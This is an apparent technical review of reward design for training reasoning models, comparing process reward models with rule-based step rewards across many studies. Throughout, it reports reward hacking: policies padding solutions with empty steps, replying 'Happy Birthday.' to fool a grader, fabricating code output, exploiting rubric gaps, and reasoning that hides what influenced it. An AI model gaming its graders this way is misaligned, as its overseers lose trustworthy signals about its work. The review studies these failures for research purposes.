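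This hardly matters for a mathematical proof, which is valid however the policy found it, but it does matter when people read a model's reasoning to learn what influenced a decision. Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models followed hidden hints without acknowledging them. A step grader would not detect such an omission if every written step was correct. Step rewards can make a model's text and answers more consistent, as in Kim and colleagues' chess experiment, but the model may still have constructed a consistent account afterwards.

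The word "faithful" can obscure this difference. Xie and colleagues report that, compared with a single rubric score, step-level rubrics raised their policy's "Faithful Reasoning Rate" from 34.5% to 46.7%. This is the share of solutions with a correct answer and no step that a model judge marked wrong. The policy attempted each of 30 contest problems once, so the increase was from 10 solutions to 14. A policy that remembered an answer and then wrote a flawless textbook solution would count as faithful by this measure.

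## Which is easier for a model in training to game?

A policy can game a rule-based reward or a PRM if the grader overrates something the policy can write. Both kinds of grader overrate some outputs, though usually for different reasons.

Testing can miss the problem because a benchmark uses a fixed set of solutions, while training changes the solutions. If a grader gives high scores to some kind of bad solution, the policy learns to write more solutions of that kind, and a rare error can become the usual case. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals with a checker that also accepted wrong answers if they were close enough. By about step 50, the models had learned to write answers the checker would accept, and the same checker code was accepting nearly all of their wrong answers.

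Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for falls.

### Adding up step scores

Suppose a PRM scores three steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, for a total of 2.0. If the policy adds three empty steps, such as "Let us think about this carefully", and each scores 0.9, the total rises to 4.7, even though the bad step remains and the lowest score is still 0.2. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that adding up step scores is the main reason policies can hack PRMs.

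Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score, the credit for step $t$ of an $n$-step solution is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The worst step therefore sets the credit for itself and for every step that led to it. In practice, the program approximates this rule by reweighting the scores before adding them:

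$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

With $T = 0.1$, the value used in training, the total in the example is 0.201 without the empty steps and 0.203 with them. In a blog post about the project, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that they rejected the product of the scores because it can't handle negative scores and shrinks towards zero in long solutions.

The paper examines a real nine-step wrong solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps only plan the work, but the PRM scored them highly. Summing the rewards gave these steps credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and gave negative credit to all six steps that did the mathematics. A policy that follows this signal learns to plan without ever solving the problem. A version of the minimum rule gave all nine steps negative credit, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step.

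Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 contest problems. Their PRM learned from PRM800K and had an average F1 of 57.5 on *ProcessBench*, which was good for its time. With summed scores, training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25. By step 80 its average on five benchmarks was about 30%, well below where it started. The table shows the averages with the minimum rule:

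| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.5% | 38.6% | 33.5% |
| Final-answer check only | 48.3% | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| PRM only | 49.3% | 45.6% | 40.3% |
| Both | 53.3% | 47.6% | 43.3% |

In the last row, the program had answers to only a tenth of the problems, which was enough to keep training steady. The 53.3% depends heavily on one benchmark, AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5% and each reward alone scored 60.0%. Without AMC23, the three trained versions of that model average between 45.3% and 46.0%. On the other two models, the combination led by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

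The figures for the PRM alone also overstate its performance, because they come from the best checkpoint saved during training. At step 270 the share of correct answers fell sharply while the PRM's reward rose, and something similar happened in every run that used only the PRM. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. The PRM's score for a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows it, so these replies weren't marked as mistakes. The minimum rule doesn't prevent this, because a one-line reply with a high score also has a high minimum.

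A third failure arose when the team compared solutions by subtracting the average score per step. This disadvantaged solutions with more steps, so the policy learned to put everything into one enormous step.

### Making every extra step cost something

*Linking Process to Outcome*, published at ICLR 2026, presents another way to make padding unprofitable, called Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM). Its model estimates $h_t$, the probability that the reasoning goes wrong at step $t$ if it was sound until then. The step's reward is

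$$r_t = \log(1-h_t)$$

The step reward $\log(1-h_t)$ is never positive, so an extra step can't raise the total. The rewards add up to the logarithm of $\prod_t (1-h_t)$, which is the estimated probability that the whole solution succeeds. If three steps have $h$ values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, that probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.16. Adding three empty steps, each with $h = 0.1$, lowers it to about 0.12.

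*Linking Process to Outcome* reports that training failed with both an ordinary PRM and a PRM trained to rank steps. Rewards climbed quickly while accuracy fell, and the policies filled their solutions with repetition. With CRM, accuracy kept improving. When training included no check of final answers, scores on six mathematics benchmarks averaged 48.5% for CRM, 42.2% for PURE and 36.9% for the ordinary PRM. The average was 43.7% with the final-answer check alone and 49.7% with the check and CRM combined.

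Some of these benchmarks are very small. CRM's 43.3% on the 2024 AIME is 13 of 30 problems, and adding the final-answer check reduced the number solved to 10. CRM still leads without that benchmark.

CRM prevents a model from gaining reward by padding its solutions, but it can still reward a correct answer reached by luck. Its training treats every solution with a correct final answer as free of fatal mistakes, so it would probably still approve Solution C's "3 × 9 = 27". In principle, it also favours very short solutions because they have fewer steps on which to lose reward, although the policy did not collapse that way in these experiments.

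### A rule that rewarded too many reasons

Hacking is hard to measure precisely when nobody can compute the true quality of a solution. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrow task where a program can compute it. In this task, access rules determine whether to allow or block an AI agent's use of a tool, based on ten features such as the user's role, the destination and whether the data include passwords. A program can check all 124,416 possible situations. The model in training receives the situation, the access rules and the decision, and explains the decision in a few sentences.

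The program identifies which features matter. A set of features is a sufficient reason if it settles the decision whatever values the other features take, and it is minimal if no feature can be dropped. The exact reward compares the features an explanation cites with these minimal reasons. It is essentially the F1 of precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (how much of a minimal reason the explanation covers), with penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. The reward gives each explanation a single score for the reasons it cites, rather than scoring successive steps.

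Suppose the access rules block interns from sending data to public websites. An explanation that cites only the role and the destination has an F1 of 1. One that cites all ten features has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33.

The team then built seven worse graders, each with one part of the exact reward broken. One of them, a hand-written sufficiency rule, checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, so a model can always pass by citing all ten features.

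Before training, the team audited each grader on prepared explanations of known quality, including padded and incomplete ones. The audit produces two numbers:

- **Selection error** is the probability that the grader prefers the worse of two explanations of different quality, with a tie counting as half.
- **The signed gap** is the grader's average score minus the true average. A grader with a positive gap is optimistic, and one with a negative gap is pessimistic.

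The two crude graders from the pencil problem illustrate this. Solutions A and B are right and C is wrong, so the pairs to compare are A with C and B with C. The arithmetic checker is optimistic because it accepts C. It gives all three solutions the same score, so both pairs are ties and its selection error is 0.5. The reference matcher is pessimistic because it rejects B. It ranks A above C but ties B with C, so its selection error is 0.25.

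Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each grader for 150 steps and used the exact rule to measure the model's true quality throughout. True quality started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final values, they come from runs with different random seeds.

| Grader | Selection error | Signed gap | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
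| Sufficiency rule | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only rule, which ignores irrelevant features | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome rule, which checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noisy rule, which misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Outdated rule, with one access rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse rule, which confuses similar features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
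| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

In the first run with the sufficiency rule, the final score under the rule was 0.940, but true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The two runs with the exact rule averaged 0.871. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. One explanation cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, and got a perfect score under the rule but 0.55 under the exact reward. The explanations did not get longer, so a developer tracking only length would have missed the problem. More generally, rewarding a model's visible reasoning can make that reasoning less reliable evidence of how the model works.

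The outcome rule failed differently, because nearly every explanation stated the right decision. The scores within a group were therefore the same, and 137 of the 150 steps gave the policy no training signal. The outdated rule often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly, and it did no clear harm.

The language-model judge did about as well as the exact rule, but this is weak evidence that learned graders are safe. There was only one run, and the judge's task was much easier than deciding whether a step of mathematics is correct. It identified which features an explanation cited, and a program computed the score from its list.

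### Can an audit predict the damage?

Arunkumar and colleagues summarize their results in a formula:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

Damage is how much lower true quality ends up than with the exact rule. The selection error is $s$, and $u$ is the share of training steps in which the scores differ within the group. The slope $\beta$ is 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones.

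In the first sufficiency run, $s$ was 0.209 and $u$ was 0.547, so the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 ≈ 0.21. The actual damage was 0.20. For the outcome rule, the formula gives about 0.07, less than half the actual damage of 0.16.

The slopes differ because an optimistic grader can reward a specific bad habit that the policy can learn, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes part of the signal by marking down good work. For the same selection error and $u$, an optimistic grader did about 2.3 times as much damage.

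The team fitted the formula to 13 runs that had already finished, so a close fit is not surprising. They then repeated the work with different software and several model configurations. The sufficiency rule reduced quality in all ten of its new runs, by more than twice the standard error in seven of them. Optimistic graders again did more damage than pessimistic ones, and the main types of failure stayed in the same order, but the constants changed. The new slopes were 0.565 and 0.175, and the sufficiency rule's damage was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The team tested several explanations for this difference, but none accounted for it.

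A developer could therefore use such an audit to compare graders, but not to forecast how much accuracy a run will lose. The results also depend on which explanations are tested. The language-model judge scored explanations slightly too low in the audit, but at the start of training it gave the policy's own explanations an average of 0.884 when their true quality was 0.731. Outside tasks like this one, people would also have to label the test solutions, and an audit without any padded solutions could miss padding entirely.

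Even a good measure of quality, such as F1, can hide a habit that a model learned in training. In tests on real access rules, the model trained with the sufficiency rule had the highest F1, 0.779. It cited almost every feature, and this padding happened to raise F1 because recall rose more than precision fell. The differences in F1 were within the margin of error, but the recall of 0.965 made the padding clear.

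### Random errors and systematic errors

Random mistakes in the reward do little harm in some settings. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs, rewarding it for the share of unit tests passed. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of programs. Average scores stayed within one point of those from error-free training when they did this up to 20% of the time, and within about two points at 30%. There were only 90 test problems, and the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of up to 2.9 points.

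Reversing a whole group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability $p$, the average signal is $1-2p$ times the correct one, ignoring small penalties for format. At $p = 0.2$, the policy gets 60% of the signal on average, in the right direction. The measure $J$ from *Rate or Fate?* is also 0.6 when both error rates are 20%. According to that theory, as long as $J$ stays positive, errors mainly change how fast the policy learns, not where it ends up.

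Even random errors do more harm in some forms than in others. With a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.891 when results were reversed for whole groups, 0.864 when they were reversed separately for each program, and 0.854 when they were reversed separately for each test. Without errors, it was 0.900. A low error rate per feature can also affect most explanations. The noisy rule in the access-rule study misread each feature 15% of the time, but with ten features, about 80% of explanations contained at least one misreading.

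Real graders tend to repeat their mistakes, so the policy can learn to exploit them. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter model as the judge, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.704, and the policy then got worse while the judge's scores kept rising. Each result comes from a single run.

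Egashira and colleagues tested repeated mistakes directly. They started with an exact checker for decimal sums and added one known flaw at a time. The effect depended mostly on the direction of the error:

| Flaw in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close | Stalls too low |
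| Accepts any response that contains "Certainly" | Stalls too low |
| Accepts any response that contains "python" | Falls almost to zero |

The last two checkers differ only in the magic word, so what the models wrote with it must explain their different results. After "Certainly", they mostly wrote ordinary, correct working. With "python", they wrote some code, did not run it, and made up the output. Rewarding this taught them to stop doing the arithmetic.

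This collapse is a problem for the view that only $J$ matters. The "python" checker never rejects a right answer, so its $J$ can't drop below zero, and the theory predicts no collapse. The theory treats error rates as fixed properties of the checker, but here the policy could change them.

A lower initial error rate did not guarantee a better result, either. Egashira and colleagues changed the second checker to accept close answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It then accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but training went worse, apparently because the one-sided reward pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

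Using an exact checker at every tenth step mostly rescued the runs that would have stalled, but only delayed the "python" collapse. The team prevented that collapse by using the checker every second step. Checking a tenth of the answers, which was enough for PURE, therefore won't always be enough. With these checks, the models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct working.

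### What false rejects do to unusual reasoning

False rejects look fairly harmless in these experiments because accuracy recovers as the policy stops writing whatever the checker rejects. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese. OLMo gamed the checker, even though its only flaw was being too strict, by adding repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

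Both models learned to write correct answers that the checker would accept, and a graph of accuracy would show little more than a delay. A grader that rejects an unusual method, as the reference matcher does, could make the policy drop that method without any visible change in accuracy. If the checker rejected every answer in some area of mathematics, the policy could not find one that it accepted and would learn nothing in that area.

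### Gaming a rubric

A policy trained against a rubric can exploit either the judging model's mistakes or gaps in the written criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models from different companies then checked the judge's decisions.

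Every 25 training steps, the team measured the share of criteria the judge newly marked as met in a response that all three stronger models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The better judge greatly reduced the problem, but a noticeable part of the policy's apparent progress was still false.

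The mistakes of the two judges were similar in kind:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them.
- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response had only implied or had left out.
- In 29%, the response covered the right topic but did not make the required point.

A PRM could make the same mistakes, for example by accepting a step that names the right theorem without checking its conditions.

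The damage also showed up on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still improving at the end of training.

Accurate judging could not make up for what the rubrics left out. Even with the stronger judge, models that applied the rubric rated the trained policy's answers higher, while models that judged overall quality without the rubric rated the original model's higher. The rubrics mostly rewarded including content, so the trained policy wrote answers that were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The sufficiency rule failed in much the same way, because adding features could only help. However, the judges without a rubric may have undervalued completeness, since nobody had established which answers were better.

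The team found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy absorbs the rubric. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the point where the three stronger models rated the policy highest. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising until about the end of training, so they gave no signal to stop earlier.

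Other researchers try to prevent gaming. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flawed rubrics before training starts. It reports that another method, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), removes a random selection of criteria at each step, so the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a judge known biases to see when a policy starts to exploit one.

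### Which loopholes can a developer find?

A developer can sometimes spot a rule's loophole before training starts. Arunkumar and colleagues predicted that the sufficiency rule would lead to padding because it doesn't penalize irrelevant features, and they recommend adding a precision term. A PRM's loopholes can be harder to predict, since few developers would think to test one on inputs like "Happy Birthday."

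But patching a rule doesn't always work. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores in a combined run, the policy began producing long, repetitive responses that still contained the right answer. The final-answer rule accepted them, and training collapsed within five steps. The team then used a program that measures repetition to score such responses 0, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the program didn't detect. The PRM also failed to detect the repetition, probably because its training data contained nothing like it.

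A sound proof checker leaves much less to exploit than most rules do. The policy can game it only by adding steps that are valid but useless, and rewarding finished proofs limits this.

The most direct comparison of rules and learned models concerns final answers in mathematics, not steps. Egashira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that model-based checkers were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers. But in training, policies exploited the model-based checkers more easily than the rules and performed worse.

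## Which trains the better model, and can the two be combined?

Most training experiments compare step rewards with outcome rewards. Yuan and colleagues' game oracles and Kim and Yun's Lean rewards, for example, were never tested against a PRM on the same task. In the closest direct comparison, the rule-based rewards clearly performed better, but the conditions favoured them.

### A decision tree against two learned graders

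Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to assess the risk of bias in clinical trials. Medical reviewers make these assessments before they combine the results of several trials, because a flaw in how a trial was run can distort its result. Their guidelines break the assessment into fixed questions and turn the answers into a verdict of low, moderate or high risk. For bias in how a trial assigned patients to treatments, the decision tree is:

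1. Does the trial's report describe how it assigned patients? If not, the risk is moderate.
2. Was the method random? If not, the risk is high.
3. Could anyone have predicted the next assignment? If so, the risk is moderate.
4. Did the groups probably differ from the start? If so, the risk is high. If not, it is low.

The policy names each question, reasons about it and answers with a label such as "random" or "non-random". It then gives a verdict. The reward is

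$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(w^{\text{n}}_t\, s^{\text{n}}_t + w^{\text{l}}_t\, s^{\text{l}}_t\big) + r_{\text{label}}$$

where $s^{\text{n}}_t$ scores the name of step $t$, $s^{\text{l}}_t$ scores its label, the two $w$ terms are fixed weights, and $r_{\text{label}}$ scores the final verdict.

Suppose a trial gave the treatment to every second patient who arrived, and the two groups were alike. The correct labels are "reported", "non-random", "predictable" and "none" (no imbalance), and the correct verdict is high risk. A flawed solution might answer "reported", "random", "unpredictable" and "likely" but still reach the verdict of high risk. If every weight is 1, the correct solution earns 4 points for names, 4 for labels and 1 for the verdict, for a total of 9. The flawed solution earns 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. An outcome reward would score them equally because both reach the correct verdict.

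The program adds all the rewards into one total per solution, as in R1-VL, so GRPO can't credit individual steps. The program also ignores the reasoning the policy writes between the name and the label.

The table shows results on CochraneForest, a set of 1,846 assessments from published reviews. The F1 is the average across the three verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. The prompted judge is a general model, GPT-OSS, and MedPRM is a PRM for medical reasoning.

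| Training | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 31.6 |
| Outcome reward only | 81.5% | 70.2 |
| Outcome reward and prompted judge | 78.2% | 56.1 |
| Outcome reward and MedPRM | 76.8% | 53.4 |
| Outcome reward and rule-based steps | 87.9% | 76.7 |
| Rule-based steps only | 40.2% | 35.3 |

In Pronesti and colleagues' table, adding either neural grader to outcome-only training lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points and F1 by 14 to 17. This contradicts their written claim that the neural graders substantially improved on outcome-only training.

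This is good evidence against adding an unsuitable PRM to a reliable outcome reward, but much weaker evidence that rules beat PRMs in general, because the rules had step labels made for this task and neither neural grader was trained on it. Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, wrote those labels. Its prompt gave the true verdict and told it to justify that verdict, so even if the reviewers had a reason that the trial's report doesn't mention, Llama had to produce labels that fit. Two master's students in language processing checked 20 examples and judged 96.7% of the labels correct. Training with the rules therefore transfers a larger model's judgement, with some of the risks of distillation. The paper doesn't test a PRM trained on the same labels, which would be a fairer comparison.

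The size of the gain is uncertain too. On two other test sets, adding rule-based step rewards to outcome-only training raised accuracy by 2.1 and 3.9 points, compared with 6.4 on CochraneForest. The paper says its training data was built from CochraneForest and an extension of it, but doesn't explain how the team kept the test trials out. Any overlap would help all the trained models, but it might help the ones with step labels more. The training algorithm also mattered about as much as the reward. With DAPO in place of GRPO, accuracy was 76.8% with outcome rewards alone and 79.2% with step rewards added.

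The paper also proves that sound solutions get a positive advantage on average and unsound ones a negative advantage. But the proof assumes that sound solutions get higher rewards on average, which is most of the conclusion. It would apply equally to a PRM that met this condition. For rewards of 0 or 1, the condition is that $J$, the measure from *Rate or Fate?*, is positive.

The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where the policy trained without an outcome reward reached only 40.2%. If it had learned to label every step correctly, the decision tree would have given it the right verdict nearly every time. So either it didn't learn the labels or it didn't learn to draw the verdict from them, and the published results don't show which.

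When trained with both rewards, the policy gave a verdict that matched its own labels in 89.5% of cases, compared with 36% to 51% for three much larger models without this training. The team did not report this figure for the outcome-only model, so we can't tell what the step rewards added. The figure also conflicts with the policy's reported accuracy of 87.9%. The policy was both right and consistent in 75.0% of cases and inconsistent in 10.5%, so it can't have been right in more than 85.5%.

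### Step rewards without an outcome reward

In a much smaller experiment, step rewards alone gave the best final answers. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* describes training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with a mixture of two rewards:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$$

The process reward is the share of the policy's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty if the solution has more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. The table gives accuracy on all 1,319 test problems and the share of solutions with logically valid reasoning on a sample of 45.

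| Reward | Right final answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | – |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | – |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |

The ten-point lead of process-only over outcome-only training comes from one run of each. It also contradicts the clinical result less directly than it seems to. The last calculation in a GSM8K reference solution usually produces the final answer, so a "process-only" reward on this dataset normally checks the answer too, whereas in the clinical experiment the verdict was separate from the steps.

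In the detailed results, the process-only model reasoned less well than the outcome-only model, although the abstract also claims better reasoning for process-only training. The process-only model wrote valid reasoning about half as often, a smaller share of its steps matched the reference (64% against 77%), and its solutions differed more from the reference in length (by 6.5 steps against 3.6). The sample is small, but it does not support the abstract's claim. On these figures, the 90/10 mixture is the better compromise, since it loses 2.6 points of accuracy but has by far the most valid reasoning of the trained models.

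The 10/90 mixture did worse than outcome rewards alone, which the team attributes to conflicting signals. The difference may also be due to chance, since each setup was run only once. A small $\lambda$, like a small $\alpha$ in R1-VL, limits the process reward only in groups that mix right and wrong answers.

### The case for using neither

Many developers leave step rewards out altogether. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 lists PRMs among the team's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

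- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
- It is hard to decide whether a step is right. Labels from models may not be good enough, and people can't label enough steps.
- A learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the training.

The team found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not worth the resources they required in large-scale reinforcement learning. It gave no figures for the failed attempt.

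The first two objections also apply to rules when the task has no formal specification. The third applies mainly to learned graders, and it matters more in long training runs than in the short runs most academic papers report. PURE's runs with only a PRM looked healthy until the policy began giving replies like "Thank you." A large developer trains for much longer, which gives the policy more time to find flaws in the PRM.

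DeepSeek later returned to learned graders. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, it trained a model to find flaws in written proofs and used that model's scores to train a model that writes proofs. Checking the final answer doesn't work for proofs, because they have no short answer to compare. However, the grader scores the proof as a whole, so DeepSeek still avoided separate rewards for each step.

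*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* reports negative results for both rules and learned judges. It uses two sets of puzzles, one about prices linked by equations and one about chains of logical implications. In about half of each set, the premises are changed so that the question is unanswerable, and the policy should recognize this. On the price puzzles, ordinary GRPO taught all three models to answer "Unknown" every time, which scores exactly 50%. Before training, the models had solved under 1% of the answerable price puzzles, so they had almost no successes on those to learn from.

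Step rewards should help in this situation, since a policy that never finishes a chain of equations may still get the first value right. The team tried rewards based on rules, judges and entropy, a measure of the policy's uncertainty. They also tried three ways of splitting solutions into steps and two ways of combining step and outcome rewards, but nothing worked. The account is less than a page long and has no figures, so we can't tell whether the rewards were inaccurate, too weak or badly combined. Step rewards can work even when a policy starts with almost no successes, as Yuan and colleagues' oracle rewards did on Sudoku.

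ANCHOR did work. It adds a correct reference solution to each group as if the policy had written it. If the policy's five attempts fail and the reference succeeds, the reference gets an advantage of +2.24 and each failure gets −0.45. GRPO alone would give all five attempts zero. On the price puzzles, ANCHOR brought the three models to 61%, 66% and 99%. Training first on easier puzzles also worked well for the two larger models. Both methods overcome the lack of successes without grading steps, but ANCHOR needs a full worked solution to every problem.

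### Formal tools label the steps and a PRM learns from them

Where step rewards are worth having, developers can divide the work between a rule and a learned model. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced FoVer, a method that uses formal tools to label steps, then trains a PRM on the labels so that it can judge ordinary prose.

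Two small language models first write solutions in a formal language. The logic solver Z3 or the proof assistant Isabelle then labels each step. For example, suppose the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A", and a solution has two steps:

- From "A implies B" and "A", conclude B.
- From "A implies B" and B, conclude C.

The solver accepts the first step and rejects the second, because C follows from the premises but not from the ones that step uses. This is the formal counterpart of Solution C in the pencil problem, where a bad step reaches the right result. Monte Carlo labeling would probably mark the second step correct, because the solution is still likely to reach the right answer.

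Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so the team checks each step separately and replaces the proofs of all the others with the placeholder "sorry", which makes Isabelle accept a statement without proof. A step that correctly builds on an earlier mistake can therefore count as right, which some conventions for human labellers don't allow.

The training set has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. The table shows how two models performed as PRMs before and after training on these steps. The first row gives the chance that a randomly chosen right step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (guessing would give 50%). The other rows give accuracy when the PRM picks one of seven solutions.

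| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Telling right steps from wrong (*ProcessBench*) | 67.4 → 77.3 | 75.9 → 85.8 |
| Choosing solutions: logic in ordinary language | 48.9 → 50.6 | 54.2 → 56.6 |
| Choosing solutions: mathematics | 53.0 → 54.7 | 64.8 → 66.2 |
| Choosing solutions: whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8 → 55.6 | 58.4 → 58.4 |
| Choosing solutions: puzzles about times, swaps and sorting | 74.0 → 80.0 | 69.7 → 70.7 |

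The first row is impressive because the PRM was trained only on formal steps but tested on steps in ordinary language. The gains in choosing solutions are much smaller, and Qwen barely improved on the two kinds of task least like the training data. With a newer and stronger base model, the average over five benchmarks rose from 86.5% to 87.2%.

Rahman and Alsharari derive a bound on how well such a PRM transfers. The bound depends on how accurate the formal labels are and how far the new task is from the training tasks. FoVer's labels are about as accurate as labels can be, so the main limit on transfer is the distance between tasks.

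A PRM trained on formal labels also learns formal standards of rigor. In one example, a solution looking for a whole number between 4.2 and 245/45 rounds the fraction to 5.44. The rounding is harmless, but FoVer's PRM gave the step a score of 0.68, while the untrained model gave it 1.00. The PRM may also score unusual reasoning too low. To keep the checking simple, FoVer removed logic problems whose solutions make temporary assumptions, and its prompt told the models not to use proof by contradiction. The PRM therefore saw no examples of this standard method in its logic data, and nobody has tested whether it now rejects the method.

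The largest gap in the evidence is that Kamoi and colleagues never trained a policy against their PRM, so their results don't show how well it would resist gaming.

### The PRM fills in when every answer is wrong

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, did use a PRM in training, but only where the final-answer check gives no signal. The rule is simple:

- If a group contains both right and wrong answers, use ordinary GRPO and ignore the PRM.
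- If every answer is wrong, use the PRM's step scores.
- If every answer is right, do nothing.

The second case is common. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts all fail with probability $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the study failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH training problems at the start and on 39.9% after a full pass through them.

In those groups, the credit for step $j$ of solution $i$ is the sum of the PRM's scores from that step to the end, compared with the average over the group:

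$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $S_i$ is the number of steps in the solution, and $\bar{c}$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the sums in the group. A step gets more credit if good steps follow it.

The table gives the average over six mathematics benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. In the "product" rows, the reward is the product of a solution's step scores.

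| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, outcome reward only | 26.6% |
| PRM product on every group | 10.0% |
| PRM product, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit on every group | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The gate clearly matters more than how the method uses the step scores. Adding it to the crude product raised the average by almost 17 points, to within about a point of the full method. The PRM's contribution looks modest, because Dr. GRPO, which corrects a bias in GRPO and uses no PRM, came within 1.2 points of VeriGate.

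The abstract gives the improvement over GRPO as about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Those figures are averages of relative gains, so a rise from 6.67% to 10% on one small benchmark counts as 50%. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6. Most of the smaller model's gain comes from AMC, a set of contest problems, and its average gain on the other five benchmarks is 1.1 points.

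Agrawal and colleagues argue that their method is harder to hack than a PRM product, and prove that the advantages stay the same if a policy's habit shifts or scales all the sums in a group equally. But padding one solution doesn't affect the group equally. Suppose two wrong solutions have step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, 0.2. The first step of the longer one gets an advantage of +1.57. If three empty steps scoring 0.9 each are added to the start of that solution, they get +1.76, +1.16 and +0.56, and the first real step drops to −0.04. PURE was designed to fix this problem with summed scores. The gate limits the damage, because the final-answer check takes over as soon as one attempt succeeds.

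The team's evidence on reward hacking is encouraging but incomplete. They scored the trained policies' solutions with a second PRM, Math-Shepherd's, which was not used in training. The policy trained on the product averaged 0.51 from its own PRM and 0.03 from the second, a clear sign that it had learned to score well with one particular PRM. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. However, both policies got under 2% of the answers right in this test, so VeriGate's higher score from the second PRM did not come with more right answers.

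A more basic difficulty is that the gate uses the PRM where its scores are probably least reliable. Problems on which all eight attempts fail are usually hard. The team's own plots show that the PRM's scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH problems but much less well on a harder set, where many correct solutions scored low.

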